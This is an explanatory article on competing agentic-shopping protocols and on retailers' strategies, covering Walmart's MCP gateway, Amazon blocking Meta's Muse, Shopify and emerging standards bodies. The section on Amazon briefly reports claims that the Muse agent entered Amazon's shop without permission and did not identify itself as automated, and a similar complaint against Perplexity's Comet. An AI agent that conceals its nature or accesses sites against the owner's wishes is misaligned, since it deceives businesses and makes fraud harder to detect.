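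Walmart may also have wanted control. With its own gateway, it runs the checkout, holds the customer data and decides which agents to admit. This explains why Walmart built a gateway better than why it chose MCP, because a shop that uses UCP also runs its own checkout and remains the seller. But with MCP, Walmart can add a spending limit, or a search for "the usual detergent" that keeps the customer's order history private, without waiting for a council to agree on a format.

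Advertising may also matter. Walmart (2025) argued in *Inside Walmart's strategy for building an agentic future* that agents may care less than people about emotive pictures, and proposed "advertising strategies tailored for agents" and search optimisation for them. Walmart chooses which detergents the search tool returns, and in what order, through the gateway. There is no evidence that it sells those positions, but they could be valuable given the position biases that Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found, and they might work better on agents than adverts labelled as sponsored.

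Agents also suit what Walmart sells. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical goods such as paper towels, food and cleaning products than for clothes or matters of taste. 虎嗅网 adds that Walmart is weaker online than Amazon, so it has more to gain from shopping that starts elsewhere. For example, a customer could get a meal plan from a fitness app and have an agent order the ingredients.

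### What happened with Instant Checkout

Walmart had already tried letting another company run its checkout. It joined OpenAI's Instant Checkout about a month after the September 2025 launch, according to Retail Dive. In March 2026, it replaced Instant Checkout with its own app inside ChatGPT, built on its shopping assistant, Sparky. A customer can still ask ChatGPT to find detergent, but then moves into Walmart's app to link an account, use loyalty benefits and pay.

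OpenAI explained in a March 24 post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360, that Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Daniel Danker, who leads AI and product design at Walmart, said that shopping could now start anywhere, but that "wherever it begins, customers still get the same personalized Walmart experience".

Danker also appears to be the source of the widely repeated figure that conversion, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was about three times worse with Instant Checkout. The figure seems to come from a March 2026 interview with Wired, in which he compared products that people could buy inside ChatGPT with products that sent them to Walmart's website to pay. For example, if 3 in every 100 people bought after clicking through to the website, about 1 in 100 would have bought inside the chat.

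The checkout screen may not explain all of the difference between the two rates, because this was not a controlled experiment. The two routes offered different products, and some products sell better than others anywhere. People who click through to a shop may also be keener to buy, which would inflate the website's rate if Walmart counted only those people, but not if it counted everyone who saw the product in ChatGPT. Still, the ratio is large enough that Walmart had reason to act on it.

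The comparison is also weak evidence of how the gateway will perform. Instant Checkout customers decided for themselves in a chat and could give up at an unfamiliar payment screen. Such a screen would not deter an agent using the gateway, and the customer may have approved the purchase in advance.

Instant Checkout probably influenced the gateway's design, though Walmart has not confirmed this. Both the app and the gateway let another company's AI start the purchase, while Walmart handles the account and the payment.

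### Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse

Amazon made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it blocked Muse. According to Sunil, Amazon said it had asked Meta to exclude its shop from Muse, but Meta had not done so. Amazon also said that Meta had no permission to enter the shop and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon made a similar complaint about Perplexity's Comet browser, and in March a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet to access Amazon's website. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI.

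As another reason, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that few people order through outside agents so far, and that the experience is neither good enough nor more convenient than going straight to the retailer's website. Some survey evidence supports his point about the experience. In a Gartner survey cited by 虎嗅网, 54% of recent users of AI shopping tools said they had to recheck everything the AI told them, and 62% felt its information had wasted their time. But the number of outside orders is a poor measure of demand at Amazon, because Amazon blocks the agents that would place them.

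Analysts suspect that data and advertising matter more. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, mostly by selling brands and sellers more prominent placement. Greg Buzek of the research firm IHL Group says Muse can read Amazon's prices and descriptions without revealing who is shopping, what they want or why they chose a product. Amazon might still deliver the order, but it would know less about the customer and have fewer chances to show adverts. Neil Saunders of GlobalData thinks Amazon is protecting a closed system but could change its mind if outside agents begin to influence a lot of shopping.

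Both explanations can be true. A shop has a legitimate interest in knowing which visitors are automated, and an agent that hides this makes fraud harder to spot. PAP and TAP let agents identify themselves, so if Amazon kept blocking agents that did so and followed its rules, the commercial explanation would look stronger.

Amazon runs its own shopping agents and does not object to them in general. Alexa for Shopping compares products, watches prices and reorders supplies within Amazon's store. Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites for customers. Amazon also joined UCP's council in April, eight months after it blocked web crawlers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The seat lets Amazon influence the protocol without having to admit any agent.

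### Home Depot and Shopify

Home Depot's policy falls between Amazon's and full openness. It allows outside agents on the condition that they identify themselves and their customer, which addresses one of Amazon's complaints. Home Depot has not committed to a single protocol either. It endorsed UCP at the launch, and Retail Dive lists it among the retailers that use ACP to help ChatGPT users find products.

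Shopify promotes its agent tools for their speed and reliability, and also as a way for merchants to reach customers in new places. Mani Fazeli, a Shopify vice president, said millions of its merchants were "open for business in ChatGPT", according to Digital Commerce 360. Shopify is enthusiastic partly because an order from Muse is about as good for its income as an order from a person. It earns fees when its merchants sell, and it does not run a large shop of its own that could lose customers to agents.

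Merchants may see it differently. If agents compare every shop's price, Shopify can gain orders overall while a merchant that used to rely on loyal customers loses orders.

### Where the protocols overlap

The table compares the protocols at each step of a purchase. A dash means the step is not one of the protocol's main functions.

| Step | MCP | UCP | ACP | PAP | TAP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
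| Find the shop or its products | Lists a shop's tools | Shop profile and catalogue | Product feeds | Finds the shop | — | — |
| Recognise the agent | — | Agent's profile | — | Agent's own key | Registered key | — |
| Sign in the customer | OAuth, optional | OAuth | — | OAuth | — | — |
| Build the basket | Carries requests | Defines the basket | Defines the basket | — | — | — |
| Place the order | Carries requests | Defines the checkout | Defines the checkout | — | — | — |
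| Pay and prove consent | — | Can include AP2 mandates | Passes a payment token | Planned | — | Signed mandates |
| Follow the order | Carries requests | Order updates | Order updates | Conversation with the shop | — | — |

UCP and ACP overlap most, because both define a basket and a checkout. A shop that supports both has to translate its prices and order statuses into two formats.

UCP and PAP both use OAuth for sign-in, so a shop can probably use one sign-in server for both, but it must keep two sets of permissions consistent. If a customer lets an agent read orders through UCP and change them through PAP, then cancels only the PAP access, the agent should still be able to read orders but not change them. If the shop presents the two as unrelated connections, the customer may think the agent has no access left.

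PAP and TAP overlap at the recognition step, and Stripe and Shopify back both. Many other companies also support more than one protocol:

| Company | UCP | ACP | PAP | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Council member | Co-creator | Developer | Partner |
| Shopify | Co-developer | Supplies product data to ChatGPT | Developer | Partner |
| Meta | Council member | Founding maintainer | Developer | No known role |
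| Visa | Endorser | No known role | Design partner | Creator |
| Home Depot | Endorser | Uses it for product discovery | No known role | No known role |
| Amazon | Council member | No known role | No known role | No known role |

This pattern suggests that the companies are not split into fixed camps. Stripe can process the payment whichever checkout protocol the shop uses, so it gains little if any of them fails. But backing a protocol can require little commitment, since endorsers and design partners don't have to use it. The table shows that companies want to keep their options open, but it doesn't show that all four protocols will last.

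### Whether the protocols combine or compete

The protocols can be seen as complementary because a single purchase could use five of them, and using one doesn't require the shop to give up another. An agent could find a shop's MCP server through PAP and sign in the customer. A TAP signature could get its requests past the shop's bot defences. The agent could then order detergent with UCP's checkout tools, which run over MCP, and attach an AP2 mandate to show that the customer agreed to pay.

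This account explains the design well but leaves out the work companies must do to use the protocols. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) discusses how companies can make sense of MCP, A2A and ARD, which come before any of the checkout or payment protocols. The protocols also keep changing. A retailer that adopted UCP and PAP early would have had to check its files, permissions and checkout against each new version.

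Supporting several protocols will probably be hardest for medium-sized retailers that run their own websites. Walmart can assign a team to each protocol. A small Shopify merchant gets UCP and PAP from Shopify without doing anything. A regional chain with its own software has neither advantage and may have to pay a company such as Adyen to translate between protocols or wait to see which ones its customers' agents use.

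Waiting to adopt a protocol is less risky for a shop than talk of a protocol war suggests. Agents can still use many ordinary websites, and the best agents now do it well. A shop that waits may lose some sales to faster competitors, but it avoids building a connection that no popular agent uses. The bigger danger is that its bot defences block customers' agents by accident, which it can fix without adopting a new protocol.

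Critics also worry that a protocol's sponsors can steer trade towards themselves. UCP's council offers some protection because it includes Google's competitors, such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But most of its ten members are technology companies. Etsy, Target, Wayfair and Amazon represent retailers and marketplaces. Small shops have no seat of their own and may have to follow rules that larger companies wrote, although Shopify has an interest in keeping its merchants in business.

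Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, worries more about the agents than the protocols. Colville welcomes the time agents could save people but warns that one company or a small group could control the agents and gain extraordinary power. In shopping, a company with most of the agents could decide which shops people see, or charge for a place among the results. The PYMNTS survey cited earlier found that merchants already expect to pay for agent sales.

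Open protocols only partly help against this. A new agent that supports PAP and UCP can reach every shop that supports them without its maker negotiating with each one, which makes it easier to challenge Muse. But shops choose protocols partly based on which agents their customers use, so the largest agent influences which protocols succeed. Shopify's decision to publish PAP files for its merchants is more valuable because Muse looks for those files first.

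Large retailers have power too. Amazon could block Muse because its customers will come to Amazon anyway, and Walmart can require an invitation because agents are less useful without Walmart. A small detergent shop has no such leverage, since an agent can easily find another seller. The choice of protocol does little to change this. A right to know why an agent excluded the shop, or customers who can easily switch agents, would protect it better, but none of the protocols in the table provides either.

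### Moves towards common rules

Competitors have begun to share control of some protocols. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body, in December 2025. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba have transferred agent technologies to the foundation to try to prevent fragmentation. Walmart's choice of MCP therefore does not tie it to a protocol that Anthropic alone controls, even though Anthropic now has its own shopping agent.

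This cooperation has produced usable rules for connecting agents to tools, but no single standard for shopping. UCP's council has produced a working specification, but OpenAI was not among the ten members named after the April expansion. Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, which is still working on a common standard for agent payments.

In late November, PYMNTS reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols to help their agents communicate. On December 7, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion were forming a consortium named Interoperable Context. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open letter in which the four companies promise to adopt and extend existing standards where they can, develop new ones together where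 they cannot, and invite rivals to join. It is not clear whether this is the work that PYMNTS reported, and the letter is a promise to cooperate rather than a finished protocol.

The consortium wants businesses to be able to change agents without losing the instructions, documents and working habits that the old agent has accumulated. Shopping is outside its purpose, but the same idea could matter to shoppers. A customer who has spent a year teaching Muse which detergent to buy, which substitutes to accept and when to deliver has a reason to stay with Muse even if a better agent appears. If the customer could take those preferences to another agent, Meta would have less power over both the customer and the shops. PAP and UCP do not cover this transfer, because they govern only what passes between an agent and a shop.
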